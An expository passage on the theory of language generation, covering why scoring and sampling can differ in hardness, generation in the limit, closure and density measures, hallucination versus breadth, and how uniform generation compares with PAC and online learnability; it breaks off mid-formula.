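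Sometimes a good evaluator exists but no efficient learner can find it. A probabilistic finite automaton moves at random among a finite number of states, emitting symbols as it moves. Someone who has the automaton can score a string quickly by adding up the probabilities of the routes that produce it. But Kearns and colleagues show that a learner with only samples can't efficiently find an evaluator for every such automaton, if learning parity functions from noisily labelled examples is hard.

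### Easy to score, hard to sample

Two years later, Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* described a class of distributions with the opposite property. A learner can efficiently find an evaluator for them, but finding even an approximate sampler is infeasible. In Tewari's account of the construction, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but producing new valid samples requires inverting a cryptographic function without the secret key.

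With digital signatures, scoring strings can be easy while generating new ones is hard. Suppose a source prints a random n-bit message followed by its signature, and each message has exactly one valid signature. Anyone with the public key can score a string by checking its signature. The probability is 1/2^n if the signature is valid and zero otherwise. But generating new valid pairs without the private key would mean forging signatures. Replaying a few thousand recorded pairs doesn't help, because the sampler would give every other pair a probability of zero, making its divergence infinite.

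The cryptographic assumption here is that no efficient program can forge a signature. Secure websites already depend on assumptions of this kind. Someone who holds the secret key can sample easily, whereas nobody has a small evaluator for the OR circuits, however much they know, if the assumption about #P is right.

### Scoring strings without scoring prefixes

A next-token model is supposed to both score and generate strings, since multiplying its probabilities gives a score and drawing from them gives a sample. To do this, it has to score prefixes as well as whole strings. Signed messages are easy to check when complete, but anyone who could score their prefixes could forge a signature by writing a message and repeatedly choosing a next bit that has positive probability. Next-token probabilities may therefore be hard to compute even when whole strings are easy to score.

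*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a language of logical formulas. Each string is a formula followed by a row of bits that makes it true. One of the paper's examples is "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)" followed by 1101, which sets A1, A2 and A4 to true and A3 to false. A program can score a string quickly by checking whether the bits satisfy the formula. If they do, the score depends only on the string's length.

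The next-token probabilities are harder to compute. After a given formula, all the satisfying rows are equally likely. The example has 11 of them, eight with A1 true and three with A1 false, so the first bit after the formula is 1 with probability 8/11. One can list all 16 rows for four variables, but 100 variables give about 10^30 rows, and no known method avoids exponential work on the worst formulas.

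A model that could compute these probabilities quickly could also quickly decide whether any given formula F has a solution. Adding a new first variable B gives the formula "not B, or F", which always has solutions because it is true whenever B is false. It has solutions with B true exactly when F has a solution, so the probability that the first bit is 1 is above zero only in that case. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

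Lin and colleagues assume that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits, again allowing unlimited effort to design the circuit for each input length. Their result therefore holds however much data and computation go into training a network, as long as the number of parameters and the work per token grow only polynomially with the length of the string.

The limitation on next-token models remains even if their probabilities only need to be approximate. Under the same assumption, no such model gives nonzero probability to all the valid strings and no others. If it gives every valid string some probability, as a softmax does, it also gives some invalid string at least as much probability as a valid one of broadly similar length.

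These theorems show that for some sources, no network of reasonable size can compute the next-token distribution, even though the chain rule guarantees that it exists. They concern worst cases and how the required resources grow with string length, and they don't identify a task at which a particular model fails. For strings up to any fixed length, a large enough lookup table could supply the distribution.

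The order of writing can also matter. *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, an online forum post, argues that an ordinary program can easily produce some distributions of responses that a next-token model cannot produce in polynomial time, assuming that factoring the product of two primes is hard on average. To produce a line such as "8051 = 83 × 97", an ordinary program picks the two primes first, multiplies them and prints the line. Checking a finished line is also easy. But a model that writes from left to right must find the factors after writing "8051 =", which is infeasible for numbers of several hundred digits with any published method on ordinary computers. Writing the product last removes the difficulty, much as reversing the path did in the star-graph experiments.

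A next-token model can also avoid the problem by writing hidden text first. For example, it could choose two primes in a scratchpad and then print the line. Lin and colleagues prove that such a model can have any language in NP as its set of possible outputs. The hidden text must come before the visible text, because anything written afterwards adds no power.

Hidden text makes scoring harder, however. The probability of a visible answer x becomes a sum over every hidden text z that could have led to it:

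p(x) = Σ p(z, x), summing over all z

In general, nobody can compute this sum efficiently. This applies to chat assistants that reason before they answer, if only the answer counts as output. One can still estimate the probability of a common answer by asking the same question many times, but this is infeasible for an answer with a probability of 10^−30. The probability of a given output is similarly hard to compute for a program that has a model write ten proofs and returns the best one.

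### Which models can do what

Other kinds of generative model divide up the two abilities differently. The table combines the accounts of Tewari and of Lin and colleagues.

| Model family | Can it sample efficiently? | Can it score a given output? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Autoregressive with hidden text | Yes | Not in general |
| Normalizing flow | Yes | Yes, exactly |
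| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Only a lower bound |
| Generative adversarial network | Yes | No |
| Diffusion | Yes, over many steps | Approximately, through a lower bound |
| Energy-based | Not in general | Yes, up to an unknown constant |

A normalizing flow passes random noise through reversible layers, so one can run it backwards from an output to the noise and compute the probability from there. A variational autoencoder also starts from noise, but many noise vectors could have led to the same output, and adding up their contributions is intractable. (Researchers also call diffusion models "score-based". In that phrase, "score" refers to the slope of the log probability, not to the probability itself.)

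Energy-based models assign each string a weight that a program can compute directly. The weights needn't sum to one, and finding their total would mean going through every string. Lin and colleagues tested a hybrid that multiplies an ordinary language model's probability by *e* to the power of a learned correction. In all their experiments, which used two architectures and three collections of text, the hybrid's predictions were slightly but reliably better than the language model's. In pilot experiments, energy-based models that didn't contain an ordinary language model did worse than comparable next-token models. So the extra expressive power of energy-based models has brought only modest gains on ordinary text.

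The hybrid has the same form as the ideal result of post-training in Lambert's derivation, with the scaled reward in place of the learned correction. A string's weight is easy to compute if the model and the checker are both fast. But a trained assistant has to write from left to right, and the ideal distribution's next-token probabilities may be too hard to compute, for the same reason as with the logical formulas. In that case, post-training can only approximate the ideal distribution.

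### From producing to judging, and back

A model that can produce X therefore can't necessarily recognise or rate it. A plain autoregressive model can always compute its own probability for a string it has written, which is one kind of rating, but this probability doesn't measure whether the string is valid. In the toy model, "no thanks" has probability 0.40 and "yes thanks" has 0.28, though both are valid replies. Similarly, a model might write correct proofs a third of the time while giving its correct and incorrect proofs similar probabilities.

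Failure at a related question does not show that correct output was luck. A program that prints "8051 = 83 × 97" is right every time, although it cannot factor a number it is given. Someone who argues that a model did not really generate X because it cannot answer questions about X would have to explain why the two tasks require the same computation.

Being able to judge something doesn't imply being able to produce it either, as signatures show. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) proves that if learning to classify examples is hard for one class of concepts, then learning to sample is hard for some other, possibly richer class. "Appreciate" in the title refers to learning to classify. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone who can judge a given kind of thing can make it, or the reverse.

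A recogniser helps a generator whose proposals are already fairly good. If a share q of a model's attempts is valid, finding a valid one with a perfect recogniser takes 1/q attempts on average. A model that gets one proof in a hundred right needs about a hundred attempts, which may be feasible. Guessing a 256-bit signature at random takes about 10^77 attempts.

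## Generation as producing valid new strings

People who build a language model have examples of text, but no grammar or recogniser for the text they want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) start from this situation in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a generator as a procedure that receives examples from an unknown language and, from some point on, produces only new strings from that language. The definition does not involve probabilities, tokens or neural networks.

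### The game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a game between a generator and an adversary, an imaginary opponent who tries to make the generator fail. Both start with the same list of candidate languages, L1, L2, L3 and so on. The list may be infinite, and each language can be any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language K from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every string in K must eventually appear.

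After each reveal, the generator outputs a string. Let S_t be the set of strings shown in the first t steps and a_t the output at step t. The generator succeeds if there is some step t* such that

a_t ∈ K and a_t ∉ S_t, for every t ≥ t*

It *generates in the limit* from the list if it succeeds for every K on the list and every order of presentation.

The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs belong to K. It has a recogniser for every candidate language, so it can check whether a string is in L7, for example, but it can't check whether a string is in K because it isn't given K's position on the list. It may make any finite number of mistakes before step t*, and may never be able to determine that it has passed t*. The languages must be infinite because otherwise the generator would run out of new strings.

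In a simple example, the strings are integers. Let P_n be the set of all integers at least −n, so P_0 is 0, 1, 2, … and P_3 starts at −3. The list contains P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on, plus Z, the set of all integers.

A generator can win this game by always outputting a positive integer larger than any number shown so far. Every language on the list contains every positive integer, so the output is valid and new from the first step. But this generator never produces a negative number, even when K is Z and half the valid numbers are negative.

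### Identifying the language instead

Mark Gold studied an older version of the game in 1967. The adversary reveals strings in the same way, but the learner has to name a language on the list instead of producing a string. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if, from some step on, its guess is always K.

No learner can do this for the list of integer languages. Suppose one could. The adversary starts by showing 0, 1, 2, … in order. If this went on forever, K would be P_0, so the learner must eventually guess P_0. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward through new positive integers. If this went on forever, K would be P_1, so the learner must eventually guess P_1. The adversary then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is Z, but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses: P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on.

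In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists avoid this problem. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set T of its strings such that no language on the list contains T and is also a proper subset of L. Once a learner has seen T, it can guess L without the risk that K is a proper subset of L. Angluin's theorem, as stated in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024), is that a list is identifiable if and only if some program can enumerate the members of a tell-tale for each language on it.

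In the integer example, the single number −n is a tell-tale for P_n, because every language on the list that contains −n contains all of P_n. Z has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers fits inside some P_m, which is a proper subset of Z. If we take Z off the list, the remaining languages are easy to identify from the smallest number shown so far.

Few interesting lists pass Angluin's test. Gold had already shown that the regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise) fail it. According to *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), researchers have often taken such results as formal support for the "poverty of the stimulus", the hypothesis in linguistics that people could not learn a language from examples without strong innate biases.

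### An algorithm for every countable list

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem is that generation has no such restriction. Generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning every list whose entries we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes the list of all infinite regular languages and the list of all infinite context-free languages.

The obvious method, generating from the first language on the list that contains every example so far, can fail. If Z comes before P_0 and K is P_0, no example ever rules out Z, so the generator could produce negative numbers forever.

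Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm takes smaller languages into account. Call a language *consistent* if it contains every string shown so far. At step t, the generator does the following:

1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards the inconsistent ones.
2. It marks a remaining language as *critical* if it is a subset of every consistent language that comes before it.
3. It outputs an unseen string from the critical language furthest down the list.

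To see why this works, suppose K is at position z. If a language before K lacks one of K's strings, it becomes inconsistent once the adversary shows that string, which must happen eventually. Only finitely many languages come before K, so after some step every consistent one among them contains all of K. From that step on, K is critical. Any critical language after K is by definition a subset of K, so once the generator has also reached position z, its output belongs to K whether it uses K or a later critical language.

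Suppose the list is Z, P_0, P_1, P_2, …, the target is P_0, and the generator tries numbers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …. The adversary first shows 0. At step 1 the generator considers only Z and outputs −1, which is a mistake. The adversary then shows 1. At step 2 the generator also considers P_0, which is critical, and outputs 2. It makes no further mistakes, because P_1 and the languages after it are not subsets of P_0 and so never become critical. If the target is Z instead, the generator never settles on Z, but it makes no mistakes because every integer is valid.

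Step 2 of the algorithm compares infinite sets, which a program can't do in general if it can only test individual strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version that compares only finite initial parts of the languages and extends them as it searches for an output. This version needs only the recognisers for the candidates.

The theorem depends on the list being countable. If every infinite set of integers is a candidate, an adversary can win by always showing the smallest non-negative integer that neither side has used. The adversary never shows a number that the generator has output, so each output is either a repeat of an example or outside K. Exactly which collections allow generation in the limit remains a key question, according to *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2025).

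### How many examples are enough

Step t* may depend on both the target and the order in which the adversary shows the strings. Li, Raman and Tewari define two stricter requirements in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). *Uniform* generation requires one number of distinct examples to be enough for every language on the list, in every order. *Non-uniform* generation lets this number depend on the target but not on the order.

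*Closure* makes both requirements easier to understand. The closure of a set of examples is the intersection of all the languages consistent with those examples, so it contains the strings that are certain to belong to K. Any unseen string in the closure is therefore a safe output. In the integer example, the closure of {4, −2} is P_2.

The generator cannot guarantee a valid new string when the closure contains nothing new. Suppose there are two candidate languages, A and B. A contains the numbers 1 to 5 and all even numbers above 5, while B contains 1 to 5 and all odd numbers above 5. After the adversary has shown 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the closure is exactly those five numbers. Whatever new number the generator outputs, the adversary can still choose a target that doesn't contain it. A sixth example shows which language is the target.

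The *closure dimension* of a list is the size of the largest set of examples whose closure is finite. For A and B, it is 5. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that uniform generation is possible exactly when the closure dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, then d + 1 distinct examples are enough, because their closure is infinite. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) compares the closure dimension's role to that of the VC dimension in classification theory.

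Every finite list has a finite closure dimension, since its languages have only finitely many intersections. Identification has no comparable guarantee. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, the two candidates are the set of all strings and the set of all even-length strings. A learner that has seen only even-length strings can't tell which candidate is the target, however many strings it has seen.

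Another of their examples shows how generation can work without relying on the closure. Each candidate consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, …, plus any finite set of other integers. The closure of the examples is always just the examples, because they might all come from the finite set. But a generator can take the two largest numbers shown, i < j, and output j + (j − i).

Suppose the target is the non-negative even numbers together with the number 9. If the adversary shows 9 and 10 first, the rule gives 11, which is wrong. Only six members of the target are 9 or smaller, so the two largest of any eight distinct examples are even and above 9, and the rule is always right after eight examples. Replacing 9 with 99 increases the number of examples needed. That number depends on the target but not on the order of the examples, as non-uniform generation allows.

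Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that every countable list of languages allows non-uniform generation. At step t, their algorithm goes through the first t languages in order and keeps a running intersection. It adds a language to the intersection only if the language is consistent with the strings seen so far and the intersection stays infinite. It then outputs an unseen string from the final intersection.

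For this stronger guarantee, the algorithm needs recognisers for the candidates and information about which intersections are infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that testing individual strings can't replace this information, even when there are only two candidate languages. If the two languages share infinitely many strings, the generator should search for an unseen one that they share. If they share only finitely many, that search may never end, so the generator should wait for an example that rules out one of the languages. A generator without this information can either search forever or make a mistake after arbitrarily many examples.

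### A generator that covers almost nothing

One objection to the definition is that a generator can succeed while omitting most of the language. The generator that outputs only positive integers does this by design, and it can omit far more. Suppose K is P_0 and the generator always outputs the smallest unused number above everything shown. The adversary alternates between showing the next power of ten (10, 100, 1,000 and so on) and the smallest number not yet shown. Only ten of the generator's outputs are below one million.

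Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a similar weakness. Its outputs may at first be so broad that they include invalid strings, then come from smaller and smaller subsets of K. They left open whether any method could produce valid strings without giving up breadth.

Charikar and Pabbaraju address this with a requirement they call *exhaustive generation*. If the examples stop at any late enough step and the generator keeps producing strings forever, it must produce only finitely many invalid strings. Its outputs from before and after that step, together with the examples, must cover all of K.

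No generator can meet this requirement on the list of integer languages. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, … until the generator, if cut off, would produce only finitely many negative numbers. This has to happen, because K might be P_0. The adversary then shows −1 and continues until the generator would produce only finitely many numbers below −1, and so on. All integers eventually appear, so K is Z. But at infinitely many stopping points, the generator would miss almost all the negative numbers, and the finitely many strings already shown or produced can't include all those it misses.

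A program can generate every string in a language without identifying the language. In another example from Charikar and Pabbaraju, the candidates are Z and every set made by removing one integer from Z. No learner can identify the target among these candidates, but a program that ignores the examples and prints 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … generates every integer in the target and makes at most one mistake.

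### Hallucination and mode collapse

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves a related result for examples drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. The examples come from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings in K. A trained generator is also a distribution. It *hallucinates* if it gives positive probability to any string outside K, and it has *mode collapse* if it gives zero probability to some unseen string in K. A generator has breadth if it does not have mode collapse. Researchers first used the term "mode collapse" for generative adversarial networks that produce only a few kinds of output.

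They show that if a list isn't identifiable, no generator in a large class can avoid both faults, however many examples it has. The class includes any generator for which a program can decide which strings have positive probability. They prove that this includes every generator that writes one token at a time using finite computation per token, even if it calls other programs.

In the version with an adversary, the core of the argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that from some point on a generator gave positive probability to exactly the strings in K. A learner could then test which of the first t strings have positive probability, and guess the first language on the list that agrees with the results. Each wrong language before K disagrees somewhere, so the learner would eventually settle on K. This contradicts the fact that identification is impossible for this list. For the version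 with random examples, Kalavasis and colleagues first have to show that randomness doesn't make such lists identifiable.

This is a very strict notion of hallucination. A language model under ancestral sampling can produce any string, so it hallucinates by definition. The theorem is informative for models that use top-k or nucleus sampling, but the definition still makes no distinction between an invalid string with probability 10^−30 and one with probability one half. The theorem therefore can't explain how often chat assistants make things up.

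It also depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. If the examples include strings labelled as outside K, breadth without hallucination is possible for every countable list. In the integer example, a learner could guess Z until it sees an integer labelled as outside K, such as −6, and use later examples to narrow down where the language begins. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical evidence for post-training with human feedback. The analogy is suggestive, but their result assumes that every string eventually appears with a correct label, whereas feedback in post-training covers a small sample of responses and is sometimes wrong.

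### Measuring coverage by density

Requiring a generator to output every string in K may be too strict, so Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure how much of K it covers. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and take the fraction of the first N that the generator ever outputs. The *lower density* is the smallest value that this fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows.

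For some targets and orders of presentation, the outputs of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm have density zero. But Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that generates in the limit and whose outputs always have positive lower density.

In the integer example, it is enough to change the cautious generator slightly, so that it outputs the smallest positive integer that neither it nor the adversary has used yet. Each turn the adversary uses at most one number and the generator uses one, so the generator produces at least about half of the positive integers. If K is Z, ordered 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, the generator's output has a lower density of at least a quarter, although it still never includes a negative number.

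*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), a follow-up to Kleinberg and Wei's paper, concerns the largest lower density that an algorithm can guarantee, which is at most one half. At nearly every turn, an adversary can show the earliest string that neither side has used, and so take at least as many of the early strings as the generator does. The adversary must eventually show the generator's outputs too, but it can do so rarely. The limit would hold even if the generator knew K from the start, so it comes from not counting strings that the adversary showed first.

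A positive density is compatible with the negative results on breadth, because density counts everything a generator outputs over an endless stream of examples, while exhaustive generation and breadth concern what it could produce after training on finitely many. Density also depends on the order in which the strings are listed. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that this order specifies which strings count as early or important. For example, if we list the integers with longer and longer runs of negative numbers between the positive ones, the positive integers have density zero.

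### Sample sizes, memory and endless errors

The main theorem doesn't limit how many examples a generator may need. Arenas and colleagues study this for finite lists, where uniform generation is always possible. Some of the languages on a list may share a finite set of strings, and the number of examples needed for uniform generation is one more than the size of the largest such set. Their results depend on the kind of language:

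| Languages on the list | Examples that uniform generation may need |
|---|---|
| Context-free | No program can compute a bound from the grammars, even for two languages |
| Regular | Double exponential in the number of languages |
| Locally threshold testable | Exponential in the size of the descriptions |
| Non-erasing pattern | At least exponential in the size of the patterns |

A locally threshold testable language is a regular language defined by how its strings start and end and by how often certain substrings occur. Suppose there are 20 symbols. One language allows each odd-numbered symbol at most once and requires each even-numbered symbol at least once, and a second language swaps the rules for odd- and even-numbered symbols. A string belongs to both only if it contains every symbol exactly once. There are 20! such strings, about 2.4 × 10^18, so uniform generation needs more examples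 than that.

The number of examples needed grows much faster for regular languages. For one family of four languages, described by fairly small automata, Arenas and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^10,000 examples.

Every pair of infinite languages has a finite bound, but no general method can compute it from context-free grammars. Arenas and colleagues prove this by showing that such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given a program, they construct two grammars whose shared strings are complete records of the program's run. One grammar checks the odd-numbered steps and the other checks the even-numbered ones. Each step in the record also carries a free mark, 0 or 1, so a program that stops after t steps gives 2^t shared strings. If we could compute a bound m from the grammars, we could run the program until 2^t exceeded m. If it hadn't stopped by then, it never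 would.

A pattern such as XX describes every string formed by writing a non-empty string twice. Pattern languages are identifiable in the limit, but uniform generation can still need exponentially many examples for two patterns. A list of languages that can be identified in the limit therefore doesn't necessarily allow generation from few examples.

A generator can produce valid new strings before it has seen that many examples. With the 20 symbols, it can output an unseen arrangement of all of them, which is valid in both languages. The adversary can force an error only after showing all 20! arrangements and nothing else. In general, an error is unavoidable only when the closure of the examples contains no other strings. On a list of k languages, this can happen for at most k − 1 different sets of examples in any one game, since at least one candidate must drop out between one such set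 and the next. This argument ignores computing time, and finding a new string in the closure may take extremely long.

Random examples also help. If a tenth of the source's strings repeat a symbol, the chance that 50 examples all fail to reveal the language is about 0.5 per cent. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for every countable list, some generator's error probability falls exponentially with the number of random examples n:

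error ≤ C × e^(−cn)

The constants C and c depend on the target and its distribution, so the error may still take a very long time to fall. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the languages models encounter have only small finite intersections. Nobody has measured these intersections for human languages, and it isn't clear what the list of candidate languages would be.

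Memory is another practical limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator uses the whole set of past examples at every step, while the cautious integer generator needs only the largest number so far. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives a similar case where every string at least as long as the shortest example is certain to be valid. A generator could then store just the length of the longest example and output a longer string. The paper also mentions work by Flammarion and colleagues on the trade-off between a learner's memory and how much of the target it learns.

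Kalavasis and colleagues consider a generator that may keep making errors forever, as real models do, by including invalid strings and leaving out valid ones. Its set of possible outputs only has to stay closer to K than to any other language on the list, where distance is the number of strings on which two sets differ. Even this is impossible on lists that aren't identifiable, at least when the set of outputs eventually stops changing and a program can test whether a string belongs to it. Tolerating errors therefore doesn't help much if the generator still has to single out the right language.

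### Hard cases and omissions

The definition deals well with some cases that trouble the loop definition. A spam filter can print only a fixed set of labels, so it soon runs out of new strings and doesn't count as a generator. A program that replays an archive fails for the same reason. A diffusion model can qualify as easily as a next-token model, since the order in which a system writes its tokens makes no difference. An output counts as an error if it is outside K or repeats an example. (For real models, it is much harder to say what counts as a repeat.)

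But the definition also excludes things people ordinarily call generation. The toy model of replies to an offer of tea doesn't qualify, because it has only three possible strings. Strictly speaking, neither does a chat assistant with a maximum output length, because it can produce only finitely many strings. The definition applies to a procedure that keeps learning from an endless supply of examples, while most deployed models have stopped training. It is therefore better suited to studying what a procedure can learn to generate from examples than to deciding whether a particular program generates.

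The basic game has no prompts, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan add them in an extension. At each step the adversary also supplies the beginning of a string, and the generator has to complete it into a new member of K. This is possible for every countable list if each prompt has arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language. However, finite lists no longer have a uniform bound on the number of examples the generator needs. Suppose two languages both contain every string that starts with "a", but of the strings that start with "b", one language contains only those of odd length and the other only those of even length. If every example starts with "a", the generator cannot reliably complete the prompt "b", however many examples it has seen.

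This definition also leaves out probability, so a generator that always produces rare strings does as well as one that produces each string in proportion to how often people use it. Arenas and colleagues mention a proposal by Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) that restores some of this information by requiring different segments of the language to appear in the output in about the same proportions as in the examples.

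The definition doesn't depend on what the strings mean either, so it applies to integers as well as sentences. The theorem would apply if K were the set of true statements or of helpful answers, as long as K was on the list and the adversary showed only members of it, but the definition still wouldn't require any particular output to be useful. If K is the set of grammatical English sentences, with no limit on length, a program could output "The soup is very good", then "The soup is very, very good", and add another "very" whenever it needs a new sentence. All of its outputs would be valid, and it could always make one longer than any example it had seen.

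## Is generating harder than predicting or classifying?

Generating can seem easier or harder than classifying, depending on the classification task and the standard for a good generator. A program that keeps adding "very" to a sentence about soup produces valid new English forever but can't judge anyone else's sentences, which suggests that generating is easier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) come close to the opposite view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they write that generating valid outputs is "in some sense harder" than classifying outputs as valid or invalid.

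### An older meaning of "generative"

Statisticians also call a classifier "generative" if it models p(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and its label y. A discriminative classifier models only p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. In 2001, Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, a generative method, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. They argued that the discriminative method is more accurate given enough data, but that the generative method can approach its own best accuracy with fewer examples.

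The toy model of replies to an offer of tea acted as a generative classifier when it labelled a reply from its second word alone. It used its joint probabilities to calculate that a reply with "thanks" as its second word has a probability of about 0.59 of being a refusal. A discriminative classifier could store only that probability and a probability of zero for "please". It would label replies equally well, but it could not generate them, because it does not store how often people say "thanks".

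A classifier that is generative in the statistical sense may never be used to generate anything. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, treats the words of a message as independent once the label is fixed. That is often good enough for sorting mail, but sampling from the filter would produce a jumble of words. Conversely, a translation system generates text but is discriminative in the statistical sense, because it models the probability of a translation given the source text. So we can't tell which task is harder from the statistical distinction between generative and discriminative models.

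### Learning to classify

Learning theory allows a more direct comparison. The setting is a list of candidate languages, as in the game of generation in the limit, and classifying means saying whether a string belongs to the target language. Learning to classify has two standard definitions.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In PAC learning, an adversary picks a target language from the list and a probability distribution over strings. The learner receives random strings from that distribution, each correctly labelled "in" or "out", and produces a rule for labelling new strings. The list is *PAC learnable* if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of examples ensures that the rule's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough for every target and every distribution.

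A list of languages is PAC learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of strings that the list *shatters*. A list shatters a set if, for every way of labelling those strings as in or out, some language on the list matches all the labels.

In online learning, an adversary chooses the strings, and no distribution is involved. In each round the adversary shows a string, the learner guesses its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label. All the correct labels must fit one language on the list. The list is *online learnable* if the worst-case number of mistakes in T rounds grows more slowly than T.

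The matching measure is the Littlestone dimension. It uses a tree of questions instead of a fixed set of strings, so the next string may depend on the previous answers. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree for which every sequence of answers fits some language on the list. It equals the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case.

The languages P_0, P_1, P_2, …, where P_n contains all integers from −n upwards, show how PAC and online learnability differ. This list has VC dimension 1, so it is PAC learnable. It can't shatter −5 and −3, for example, because any P_n that contains −5 also contains −3. But it isn't online learnable. Suppose the adversary starts with the 1,024 languages P_0 to P_1023 and asks about −512, which belongs to half of them. Whatever the learner guesses, the adversary gives the other answer, then asks about the middle of the remaining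 half. The adversary can force ten mistakes in ten rounds this way, and more if it starts with more languages. However, every online learnable list is PAC learnable.

### Neither ability implies the other

In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari compare both definitions with uniform generation, which requires the same number of distinct examples to be enough for every language on the list. They restrict the comparison to countable lists. Every countable list allows generation in the limit, and even non-uniform generation, so uniform generation is the only one of the three that some countable lists allow and others don't.

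Online learnability implies PAC learnability, so six combinations are logically possible. The paper proves that a countable list exists for each of the six. The table gives examples from the paper's appendix, with small changes to the first two.

| Languages on the list | PAC learnable? | Online learnable? | Uniformly generatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All even numbers plus any finite set of odd ones | No | No | Yes |
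| Two languages for each block of strings (explained below) | Yes | Yes | No |
| All integers up to 0 plus one positive integer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All integers from some positive number upwards | Yes | No | Yes |
| The block languages together with all integers from some positive number upwards | Yes | No | No |
| All positive integers except a finite set | No | No | No |

So knowing that a list is PAC or online learnable doesn't tell us whether it is uniformly generatable, and the reverse inference fails too.

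Every language on the even-number list contains all the even numbers, so the generator can output any unseen even number from the first step. A classifier also has to label the odd numbers. Suppose each example is a random draw from 1,000 odd numbers, and the adversary has flipped a coin for each number to decide whether it belongs to the target. After 100 labelled examples, at least 900 numbers remain unlabelled. Any rule gets half of these wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 45 per cent. For any larger sample, the adversary can use a larger set of odd numbers, so the list isn't PAC learnable.

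The appendix proves this with the integers up to 0 in place of the even numbers and the positive integers in place of the odd ones, which is the same list with the numbers renamed. It also gives a geometric version, in which the "strings" are points with rational coordinates and each "language" is the set of points in a convex polygon. If the points lie on a circle, any selection of them can be separated from the rest by a polygon, so the VC dimension is infinite. But a generator that has seen two distinct points can keep producing new ones on the segment between them. (The appendix claims that one point is enough. That looks like a slip, since small polygons around a single point have no other point in common, but it doesn't affect the conclusion.)

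The block list is an example of the opposite case. For each whole number n, it contains two infinite languages, A_n and B_n, that share a block of exactly n strings. Languages with different values of n share no strings.

A classifier can learn any target language on this list with at most two mistakes. It guesses "out" until it is wrong, and the first mistake gives it a string from the target. If that string belongs to only one language on the list, that language is the target. If the string comes from block n, only A_n and B_n remain possible, and one more mistake is enough to tell them apart.

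No generator can succeed uniformly on the block list. Once the adversary has shown all n strings of block n, the examples fit both A_n and B_n, which share no other strings. Any new string is therefore outside at least one of the two, and the adversary can still choose that language as the target. Since n can be as large as we like, no fixed number of examples is enough.

The appendix uses the blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. It completes each block with either all negative even numbers or all negative odd numbers, instead of giving every language its own remainder. The classifier makes at most one mistake on the block and one on the remainder, and the paper proves that the Littlestone dimension is exactly 2. After the last string of a block, the generator has the same problem as before.

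These examples suggest why neither task is always harder than the other. A generator can choose to produce only even numbers, while a classifier must answer whatever the adversary asks. The generator's disadvantage is that it never finds out whether its outputs were valid, whereas an online classifier learns the right answer after every guess.

Combining lists also affects the two tasks differently. The union of two PAC learnable lists is PAC learnable, and the same is true of online learning. But adding one language, the set of all odd numbers, to the even-number list makes uniform generation impossible. After the adversary has shown 1, 3, 5 and so on up to any point, the target might be all the odd numbers, or all the even numbers plus just the odd ones shown, and those two languages have no unseen string in common.

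### Counting mistakes

Uniform generation is a demanding standard because it limits when the last mistake can happen. On the block list, a generator can fail it while making very few mistakes. The generator can output unseen strings from the block until they run out, then guess between A_n and B_n. If the guess is wrong, the next new example reveals the target.

*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) therefore counts invalid outputs instead. In each round the generator outputs a string, then the adversary shows a new example. A generator is *no-regret* if its worst-case number of invalid outputs in T rounds, over all targets and orders of examples, grows more slowly than T. The novelty requirement is slightly weaker than before, because the generator may repeat an output until the adversary shows it. On the block list, a generator can avoid making more than two mistakes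 under these rules, one before it has seen any examples and one when the block runs out.

Their main result about prediction is that every list with a finite Littlestone dimension d allows no-regret generation. If T is at least d / 2, the best generator for T rounds makes at most

log₂ [C(2T, 0) + C(2T, 1) + … + C(2T, d)]

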